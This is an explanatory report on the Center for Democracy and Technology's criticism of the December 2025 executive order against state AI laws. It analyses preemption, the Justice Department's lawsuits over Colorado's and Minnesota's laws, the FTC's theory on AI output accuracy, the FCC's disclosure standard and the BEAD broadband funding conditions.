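# The Center for Democracy and Technology's criticism of the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

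## What does the executive order do, and what did CDT say about it?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) opposed Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025, to curb state laws on artificial intelligence. CDT argued that Trump meant to scare states out of regulating AI, and that only Congress can override state law. It also argued that the order does nothing about the harms AI systems already cause.

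CDT is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., with an office in Brussels. Jerry Berman and four others founded it in 1994. It campaigns for privacy, free expression and civil rights in the use of technology. Its staff also advise lawmakers and state officials, so CDT responded to the order as an advocate with a stake in state policy.

States have written much of American AI law because Congress has passed no general AI statute. Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025) reports that 38 states adopted or enacted AI measures in 2025. South Dakota, for example, banned using deepfakes (realistic fake photos or videos) to influence an election. A 2024 Colorado law requires developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by automated systems. California's 2025 law applies to developers of the most advanced models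 and aims to prevent catastrophes that cause dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

Trump argued against this arrangement, saying companies cannot answer to so many authorities. "They can't go to 50 different sources," he said at the signing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). He added that a single source could also disapprove of a company's plans.

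### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can announce policy and direct how departments use their existing powers, but it is not a statute and generally cannot cancel a state law.

Canceling state law takes preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The doctrine rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" whatever a state has enacted. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides the doctrine into express and implied preemption, and the implied kind has two main forms, field and conflict:

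- Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation states in its text that it overrides state law.
- Field preemption occurs when federal rules cover a subject so completely, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that states have no room to add rules of their own.
- Conflict preemption occurs when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve.

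To decide whether federal law preempts a state law, courts look above all at what Congress intended, which they infer from the statute's text, structure and purpose, as Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) explains. Regulations count as federal law, so an agency can sometimes preempt a state law by making a rule, but only if Congress has given it the authority to make that rule.

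Trump's order directs officials to work on measures that could lead to preemption of state AI laws later, or could make those laws harder to pass and enforce in the meantime. Charlie Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that the order does not itself claim to preempt anything, despite headlines that suggested otherwise.

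### The working sections and their deadlines

The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2025), opens with three complaints about state regulation. The first is that fifty different regimes make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. The second is that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The order's example is Colorado's law, which "may even force AI models to produce false results". The third is that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. Section 2 sets the policy, which is that the United States is to sustain and enhance its global AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Officials must measure state laws against this policy in nearly everything that follows.

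Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to establish an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. It can sue, but a state may keep enforcing its law unless a court blocks it.

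Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The Secretary must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy, along with laws that the task force should look at. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers or deployers (the businesses and agencies that put AI systems to use) to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary otherwise has wide discretion. The evaluation may also name state laws that promote innovation. Listing a law as onerous does not change its legal force, but it exposes the state to the funding conditions in section 5.

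The narrower of the two conditions applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a federal program of about $42.5 billion for expanding internet access. By the same date in March, the Commerce Department had to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, the part of a state's allotment left after it has paid for building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these funds total more than $21 billion nationwide. Under the order, states lose eligibility only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and how much federal law allows is disputed.

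The broader part has no deadline and no dollar figure. All federal agencies must review their discretionary grants and determine whether they may attach conditions to them. The conditions would bar states from enacting conflicting AI laws and require states that already have such laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant runs. These laws include any that the task force has challenged. As written, the order would therefore let an agency ask a state to shelve its law before the Justice Department had won a case or even reached a hearing. Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, because smaller conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money more than California or New York does.

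Two other sections direct independent regulators to act. Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission may decide not to adopt one. The chairman has 90 days to open the proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list, so a late list also pushes back the FCC's deadline.

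Section 7 concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman had until March 11, 2026 to issue a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI models, including when it preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The reasoning is roughly that if a state makes a company alter an accurate answer, the company deceives its customers, which federal law forbids. Since the company cannot obey both laws, the argument goes, the state law must give way. Bullock presumes that Colorado's law is a target. Its supporters would dispute that it requires anyone to falsify anything.

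Section 8 instructs the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (then David Sacks) and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (Michael Kratsios) to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The order set no deadline for this task. On March 20, 2026, the White House released the resulting four-page document, which Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes as thin on details. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it covers seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property, workforce development and the preemption of certain state AI laws. The recommendation could lead to broad preemption more directly than anything else the order sets in motion, but it has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

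Under the order's closing provisions, officials must carry it out consistently with applicable law, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the federal government.

### Where the exceptions apply

Much early discussion of the order focused on its exceptions. The recommendation to Congress may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exceptions also includes "other topics as shall be determined".

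The exceptions are in section 8(b) and restrict only the legislative recommendation. Stateline mistakenly described them as binding the task force. Sacks and Kratsios could not ask Congress to preempt a state law that restricts what chatbots may say to minors, for example, but the Attorney General could still sue over it, the Commerce Department could list it as onerous, and an agency could try to attach a grant condition to it.

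Sacks said the administration would leave child safety laws alone, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Some commentators on the right also expected agencies to use their discretion to spare these laws. Bullock doubts that a blanket policy of restraint would hold, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it. The Center for American Progress, in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, concluded that the order breaks the administration's promises to exempt child safety and data center laws. Even if Sacks was sincere, his assurance is about how officials will behave, and they can change their minds without amending the order.

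### CDT's response

Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president and CEO, responded on the night of the signing. In the statement Bloomberg Government carried, she called the order "designed to chill state-level action" to oversee the developers and deployers of AI systems and hold them accountable. In American legal usage, "chill" means to deter people from doing something they are entitled to do by making them fear the consequences. Givens said the order did nothing about AI's "real and documented harms" and that states should not face threats of legal attack for protecting their residents. Lau and colleagues also quote her as saying that "only Congress can preempt state laws" and that it had twice rightly declined to do so. She urged state lawmakers not to be deterred.

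Travis Hall, CDT's director for state engagement, told The New York Times, "The president cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop." CDT reprinted the remark in its *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025). Hall said preemption was a question for Congress, which had considered and rejected it and should continue to reject it. He told Stateline there was "no doubt" that the order was intended to chill any actual oversight, accountability or regulation.

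CDT also published a separate post on the order, which it summarized in the same December 18 newsletter. In the summary, CDT calls the attempt to bar state AI legislation "inherently flawed". It says Congress has repeatedly refused to pass a moratorium, a multi-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which CDT had opposed. Given that refusal, CDT calls the order a reckless attempt to free AI developers and deployers from accountability through "threats and bluster". The summary contains no legal analysis of particular sections of the order.

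These statements mix claims about law, about purpose and about effect, and the claims do not stand or fall together.

Hall is right that the president cannot preempt state laws on his own, but the order's text does not claim that he can. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) agrees with Hall about the president's power and adds that Congress has not delegated the power to preempt to him. Givens's version, that only Congress can preempt, correctly identifies the source of the power but leaves out agencies that make rules under authority Congress has given them. Sections 6 and 7 depend on the FCC and the FTC having that kind of authority over AI. Neither remark settles whether they do, or whether the lawsuits and funding conditions would survive in court.

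The record partly supports the claim about purpose. Trump wrote that his administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" until a national standard exists, and a grant condition that rewards a state for not enacting a law is designed to deter it from doing so. The disagreement is over motive. CDT sees an effort to spare companies from accountability. Trump spoke of competition with China and the need for a single authority, and Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Stateline that a patchwork of state laws would make innovation very hard. Bloomberg Government reported that the order followed months of lobbying by AI companies led by OpenAI and Google, and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbying shows that these companies wanted the order, but it is consistent with either account of the motive. Hall's wording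 goes further than the text, which targets laws that conflict with the policy, not every form of oversight.

Givens said the order was designed to chill state action, which is a claim about its intent, not its effect. Hall told Stateline he could not imagine state legislators giving up on the subject, though he thought some might fear retaliation from the administration. Lawmakers of both parties told Stateline that they would carry on, and Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's law, dismissed the order as "a bunch of hot air". In December 2025 CDT was describing a risk, and only the later actions of legislatures and governors could show whether it came about.

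The order's text largely supports CDT's complaint about unaddressed harms. No section requires AI developers or deployers to do anything. The opening section lists children, copyright and the safeguarding of communities as matters for a future federal law. The FCC's disclosure standard comes closest to a new duty on companies, but the commission may decide not to adopt one.

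## Can federal lawsuits and agency rules override state AI laws?

The order is meant to displace state AI laws without Congress through lawsuits by the Justice Department, a policy statement from the FTC and a disclosure standard from the FCC. Each has to rest on law that predates the order. Sacks said at the signing that the order gave Trump "tools to push back" while the administration worked with Congress, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order as a short-term way to discourage state overreach. Both he and Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to make preemption permanent. CDT and the order's defenders agree that the final decision belongs to Congress, but disagree about what the executive branch should do in the meantime.

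### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

The order gives the AI Litigation Task Force no new grounds to sue. The task force must still persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute or regulation. The order's catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment guides the Justice Department's lawyers, but judges owe that judgment no deference.

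The first ground the order lists for challenging state AI laws is interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and courts have inferred that this limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Bullock presumes that the order draws on Andreessen Horowitz's September 2025 argument that some state AI laws burden interstate commerce excessively and are unlikely to make residents much safer. A developer that sells one model nationwide may in practice have to build it to the strictest state's rules.

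The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped confinement, and nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business practices elsewhere. As Bullock reads Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, a state law generally survives unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses to favor local ones. Even proponents of the commerce argument typically concede that the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate in this way.

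They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court allowed challenges to even-handed laws whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to their local benefits. Challengers can still use this test after *Ross*, because six of the nine justices said in separate opinions that courts could weigh burdens against benefits. But *Pike* concerned Arizona's requirement that its cantaloupes be packed in the state to benefit local growers, and the Court expressly distinguished this requirement from safety laws. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety duties on developers of advanced models, a judge would have to decide that the legislature had overrated the law's safety benefits. Bullock thinks that unlikely, though he accepts that a law exempting in-state developers would probably fail. His reading is persuasive for disclosure rules, but the commerce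 argument would be stronger if two states imposed requirements that no single model could meet.

The task force may also argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. Bullock added that companies could already bring such claims themselves, but in December 2025 he knew of none that had done so against the most prominent state AI laws.

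CDT's Travis Hall criticized how officials would choose which state laws to target. Hall had worked on digital policy for more than six years at a bureau of the Commerce Department, the agency that must list the onerous laws. He told the IAPP he did not believe the department would base its review on "technical or legal analysis rather than political considerations". He said any threshold for effects on interstate commerce "would likely be arbitrary", and the process would "likely drive even greater regulatory uncertainty" than the states' own lawmaking.

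Tyler Bridegan, a former Texas privacy enforcement official, described to the IAPP how that uncertainty might affect companies. Courts tend to block parts of a law more readily than the whole law, and while a case is pending, a company may be violating a law that a judge will later suspend. A defender of the order could answer that any constitutional challenge creates temporary uncertainty, which a ruling would resolve.

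Commerce missed its March 11 deadline, and the list was still unpublished when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), some time after April 24. It is unclear whether the department has released it since, so Hall's prediction of a political review remains untested. But the delay supports part of his warning about uncertainty, because states and companies had to plan without knowing which laws the administration considered onerous.

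### The court fight over Colorado's law

The Justice Department went to court without waiting for the list. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 24-205, the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The United States asked to join on xAI's side on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

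The government joined the case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows it to intervene in an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies is of general public importance. It could have done so without Trump's order. Jenner & Block noted that the government's complaint left out effects on interstate commerce.

The Justice Department (2026) argued instead that Colorado's law violates equal protection in two ways. The law requires companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning results that are worse for one race or sex, and it exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department said in its complaint that deployers who fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, and so will treat people according to race and sex.

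The exemption is the more vulnerable of the two, particularly since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. The attack on disparate impact goes much further, because federal employment law has held employers liable for unjustified disparate impact since 1971. A ruling that states may not require companies to check for it could also put that federal law in doubt.

No judge has ruled on these issues. All sides asked for a pause because state legislators might replace the law before it took effect, Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on April 27. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado completes its implementing rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block enforcement. The pause ends 14 days after the court rules on that request, and Weiser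 cannot investigate or penalize violations that occur before then.

In May the legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing state anti-discrimination law applies |
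| Deployers' preparation | Impact assessment and risk management policy | Neither |
| People affected | Notice, an explanation of the decision, a chance to correct data | Notice, then after an adverse decision a right to request and correct data and obtain human review |
| Start date | June 30, 2026, after delays; never took effect | January 1, 2027 |

Federal pressure may have hurried the change, but it did not start it. Legislators introduced the bill and the governor signed it within two weeks, under what LexBlog (2026) called "escalating federal headwinds". But in August 2025, four months before the order, Governor Jared Polis had called a special session to revise the law after industry criticism. The working group that drafted the replacement released its framework on March 17, before xAI sued.

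The pause also covers the replacement law, so Weiser may be unable to enforce it when it takes effect in January. Colorado has published draft rules, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, and the final rules will restart the case. xAI may have to amend its complaint, because the duty it challenged no longer exists. As of mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction.

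### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's law has so far stayed in force despite a challenge that the federal government supported. Its legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that generate nude or sexualized images of people. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, days before the ban took effect. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department took no side on whether the court should block the law, The Next Web noted in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. It argued that Minnesota defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does, so the ban would cover an artificial image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The department also invoked Trump's order in the filing, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight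 against nudify ban* (2026).

The court denied xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that the court found the likely harms and the public interest weighed heavily in the state's favor. The judge also counted xAI's delay in filing the lawsuit against the company. The ruling keeps the nudification ban in force during the lawsuit but does not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

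The case is relevant to Sacks's assurance that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Attorney General Keith Ellison defends the ban partly because people have used these tools to make sexual images of children. The Justice Department argued that the law is too broad but did not ask the court to block it.

xAI sued first in both cases. The department is not known to have started a suit of its own against a state AI law, and it did not answer when Axios asked whether the Colorado intervention was part of the task force's work. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department set up another task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The relationship between the two task forces is unclear.

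### The FTC's deception theory

On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2-0 to propose the policy statement that Trump had requested. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which the commission understands as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies market their systems as giving the best answer they can, so a company that steers its system away from a correct answer without telling users may deceive them.

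If a state law requires the steering, the company cannot obey both state and federal law. The FTC (2026) concludes that federal law implicitly overrides such a state law as far as the two conflict, and gives Colorado's law as its example. According to Arnold & Porter, the commission thinks that law's replacement raises many of the same concerns, because the threat of liability still pressures developers to alter outputs.

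Hiring under Colorado's original law is one case where this reasoning works. Suppose an employer buys a model that scores job applicants and recommends interviews for 40 of every 100 men but only 20 of every 100 women. The law would have required the employer to assess the risk of discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent it.

If the developer trained the model on the decisions of managers who passed over capable women, the scores understate how well women would do the job. Correcting the scores makes the model more accurate, so the state has not suppressed truthful output. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly argued to the FTC in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) that bias is itself a source of inaccuracy.

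The FTC's argument is stronger if the model predicts performance equally well for both sexes and the gap reflects a real difference in experience among the applicants. Suppose the developer, afraid of liability, secretly raises women's scores until the rates match but still advertises the scores as its best prediction of performance. The employer is then paying for a prediction it does not get, and the FTC would have a plausible deception case.

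However, that case would be about the developer's failure to disclose, and Colorado never required developers to stay silent. Its original law made them give deployers documentation of known or foreseeable discrimination risks. In *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), reposted by Compliance Alliance, the FTC concedes that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If the developer can adjust the scores and disclose the adjustment, it can obey both laws.

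The FTC would then have to argue that Colorado obstructs what Congress wanted from Section 5. That is difficult because Congress wrote a general ban on deception that does not mention AI. The technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) told the commission in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". It added that state consumer protection laws stand unless they conflict so directly with the federal law that the two cannot coexist.

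"Truthful" is also an awkward word for a hiring score, which depends partly on what the employer chooses to value. Colorado's law regulated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. The theory would better fit a state law that made a chatbot give a false answer to a factual question.

CDT did not address the deception theory in its December 2025 statements on the order, but other groups did when the FTC asked for comments. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, argued that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems but urged restraint, because a broad reading of Section 5 would involve federal regulators in deciding what counts as accurate.

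The FDD, a national security think tank, expressed support in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It argued that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. This is a good reason to pursue companies that secretly distort answers, but it does not show that Congress meant Section 5 to override state discrimination law.

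As far as the public record shows, the statement is still a proposal. In a final version, the FTC would explain how it intends to enforce Section 5, but the statement would not bind courts or stop a state from enforcing its own law. It could still influence companies. Arnold & Porter advises developers to be ready to show, if the FTC asks, that they changed a model's outputs for disclosed, legitimate reasons. The firm also advises them to prepare for Colorado's new law, which carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

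### The FCC's disclosure standard

A federal disclosure standard for AI models could override transparency rules like California's, which require developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information. The FCC would need authority from Congress to preempt those rules.

The Communications Act of 1934 covers communication by wire and radio. Elliot Tarloff, formerly the FCC's senior official for privacy, told the IAPP that he could not think of "any statutory hook" in it for preempting state AI laws. The FCC does not regulate banks or newspapers just because they reach customers over the internet, and the same reasoning would apply to chatbots. One possible basis for preemption is section 253 of the act, which lets the commission override state requirements that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications services. But it is not obvious that an AI model is a telecommunications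 service, or that requiring a company to publish safety information would prohibit it from providing one.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) further weakens the FCC's position. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. Under that doctrine, the FCC could have argued that the Communications Act was unclear about AI and that its own reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Givens's claim that only Congress can preempt state law is nearly right when applied to the FCC and AI, but CDT's December statements did not make this argument about the FCC.

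Tarloff defended the order by pointing out that it requires the chairman only to "initiate a proceeding". He expected a notice of inquiry, in which the commission asks for comments without proposing a rule. At that stage, states could put their objections on the record, and no state law would be overridden.

The missing Commerce list also delayed the FCC's deadline. It is unclear whether the FCC has since opened a proceeding, and no CDT filing in one is known.

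## Can federal money be withheld from states because of their AI laws?

The order's funding conditions work differently from its lawsuits and agency rules. Withholding a grant does not preempt a state's AI law, because the state can still keep and enforce it. Hall's remark that the president cannot preempt state laws by executive order therefore does not show that the funding conditions in section 5 are unlawful. Whether officials may withhold a grant because of a state's AI law depends mainly on what Congress wrote when it created that grant.

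### How BEAD money reaches a state

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law. A formula divides the money according to each state's share of the homes and businesses that lack adequate internet service, with adjustments for places that are expensive to reach. Each state must then submit an initial and a final plan to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program. Once NTIA approves, the state can draw on its share and pay internet providers to build networks.

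Deployment means building networks to homes and businesses. Officials use "non-deployment" for the other ways the statute lets states spend BEAD money. States can use it to connect institutions that serve the community, make maps, wire apartment buildings, help people get online (for example, with affordable devices), and do anything else NTIA finds necessary for the program's goals.

The non-deployment funds are so large because the Trump administration cut the cost of building. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) blamed the Biden administration for "non-statutory burdens and red tape" and for failing to start any construction. McGrail's *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026) reports that NTIA dropped the preference for fiber-optic cable, made states rerun their bidding with satellite and wireless companies competing, and withdrew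 its approval for non-deployment spending. About $21 billion, half the program's funding, was left over.

The order lets the Commerce Department set conditions on all the program's remaining money, but the ban it requires for states with onerous AI laws covers only non-deployment funds. A state on the department's list would keep its construction money.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) puts the state's BEAD funding at about $1.86 billion. NTIA approved the state's final plan in July 2026, and Fierce Network (2026) reports that the plan awards $1.42 billion to connect 270,571 locations, a little over half of them by fiber. That leaves roughly $440 million, or 24 percent of the total, that the state could lose over its AI laws.

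West Virginia has more at stake than California, which has over twenty times as many people. McGrail puts West Virginia's non-deployment funds at about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget, or about $570 million. These figures support Bullock's point that the condition would affect small rural states most, rather than the states whose AI laws the administration most dislikes.

### Discretionary grants

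The order's second way of withholding money involves discretionary grants, which fund far more than broadband. An agency chooses which applicants receive these grants, whereas a formula program like BEAD gives every state a share set by Congress. The order could lead agencies to ask a state to suspend its AI law for the duration of a discretionary grant.

Suppose a state wins a three-year grant to modernize its courts and has a law requiring companies to explain automated hiring decisions. If the grant carried this condition, the hiring law would remain law, but the state could not enforce it for three years without breaking the agreement. Rejected job applicants would lose the state's help even though the grant has nothing to do with hiring.

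The order requires agencies to find out whether they may impose the condition, but does not impose it itself. They must consult the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which the leaked November draft did not require. Bullock doubted that David Sacks, who then held the post, had enough staff to review every agency's response, but thought the requirement might make agencies slightly more willing to withhold money. It is unclear what the agencies have concluded.

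Under BEAD's general terms, states already commit not to enforce laws on broadband rates or net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally) against companies that receive BEAD money. A state that leaves the required wording out of its contracts puts its whole award at risk, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA Tells BEAD Subgrantees to Flag States That Alter Required Contract Language*.

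California tested those terms in November 2026 when it accepted its BEAD money but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, according to Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). Advocacy groups had urged the state to turn down the $1.4 billion because they feared for its regulations. Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reported that the state's letter did not change NTIA's position. The dispute does not involve AI, but it suggests that even a large, wealthy state finds it hard to refuse the money. Terms about AI also lack the obvious connection to a broadband grant that terms about broadband prices have.

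### CDT's objection

CDT made its fullest argument about BEAD in June 2025, six months before the order, when the Senate was considering a budget provision that tied BEAD money to a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Eric Null of CDT argued that states would have to choose between money for internet access and protecting their residents from AI harms. The two "should happen hand-in-hand, not be an either-or choice", he said in CDT's newsletter *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). He also warned that AI companies in the states that took the money would not be accountable under state or federal law.

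The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, replied that the choice was voluntary. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, the committee said only states that wanted part of a new $500 million would have to pause enforcement. An earlier version of the proposal would have taken existing BEAD money from states that refused.

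Like Null, Weiner (2025), a former chief counsel of NTIA, objected to the link and described a stark choice for states in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the moratorium itself, but warned in the center's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) that joining two unrelated policies could undermine innovation in both.

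Null's central complaint also applies to the order, which makes states weigh broadband money against AI protections. In one respect the complaint is stronger against the order. Many states had already planned to spend part of their BEAD shares on devices and digital skills, so the order's defenders cannot say, as the committee did, that states risk losing only new money.

Other parts of the criticism apply less well to the order, which does not withhold construction money and covers only AI laws that the Commerce Department considers onerous. A state could therefore repeal a listed law and keep its other AI laws. Null's warning about companies with no accountability applies better to a general moratorium than to this condition.

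Null was also criticizing a policy that Congress had the power to adopt, and he did not discuss whether NTIA could impose a similar condition by itself. Others have argued that it legally cannot. No later CDT statement on BEAD is known.

### Did Congress give NTIA this power?

The order relies on subsections (e) and (f) of the BEAD statute, neither of which mentions AI. Under subsection (e), NTIA may approve a state's plan only if "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the statute's purposes and complies with subsection (f), which lists the permitted uses.

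The administration's argument has to rest on the words "public interest" and "purposes". The order says that fragmented state AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that depend on them. On this view, people want fast connections partly to use AI, so a state that burdens AI makes the networks less valuable. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

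McGrail finds this unconvincing. He works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and formerly advised the deputy commerce secretary. He argues that under subsection (e), NTIA judges how a state would spend the money, not what other laws it has. Congress also fixed each state's share by formula, and NTIA must redistribute any unused share by the same formula. If NTIA could disqualify states for unrelated reasons, it could override that formula. McGrail adds that the administration's reasoning has no limit, since NTIA could equally punish a state for restricting cryptocurrency, which also uses the internet.

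His reading fits the text better, though a state's AI law could sometimes make its spending plan unworkable. If a state asked for money to offer remote medical care with an AI tool that its own law prohibits, NTIA could reasonably reject the plan. But a law against discrimination in hiring does not stop anyone from installing cable or lending laptops.

Earlier officials also added terms that Congress had not spelled out, including labor and climate requirements, and the administration could fairly cite that practice in its defense. But NTIA condemned those terms as "non-statutory" when it removed them in 2025, and an AI condition would be open to the same criticism.

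If a court found the statute ambiguous, the states would probably still have the advantage. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. McGrail thinks a $21 billion intervention in AI policy qualifies, but acknowledges that courts have applied the doctrine mainly to regulation, not to grants. The rule that grant conditions must be unambiguous is a safer argument for the states, because the Supreme Court developed it for federal spending.

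### The constitutional limits on grant conditions

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said a condition on federal money must serve the general welfare, give states clear notice, relate to the federal interest in the program and not violate another part of the Constitution. It also must not pressure states so heavily that they have no real choice. Three of these limits matter most for BEAD.

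To have clear notice of an AI condition, states must be able to find it in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. NTIA could announce the condition before states accept the leftover money, so they would know what they were agreeing to, but that would not be enough by itself. Whether states have clear notice therefore depends on whether Congress gave NTIA the power to impose the condition.

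**Relation to the program.** The drinking age was directly connected to highway safety because young people drove across state lines to drink. AI laws are much more loosely connected to rural broadband. McGrail expects that a judge who reads the statute as including AI promotion among BEAD's purposes would probably also find the condition related to the program.

The states' case is weakest on coercion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take all of a state's existing Medicaid money if it refused to expand the program. That money made up more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. West Virginia's 2.8 percent is closer to South Dakota's figure, and it is a one-time sum.

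Null's "either-or choice" objection is therefore stronger against the policy than against its constitutionality. The Court lets the federal government offer states unwelcome choices, as long as Congress has authorized them and the state can realistically refuse.

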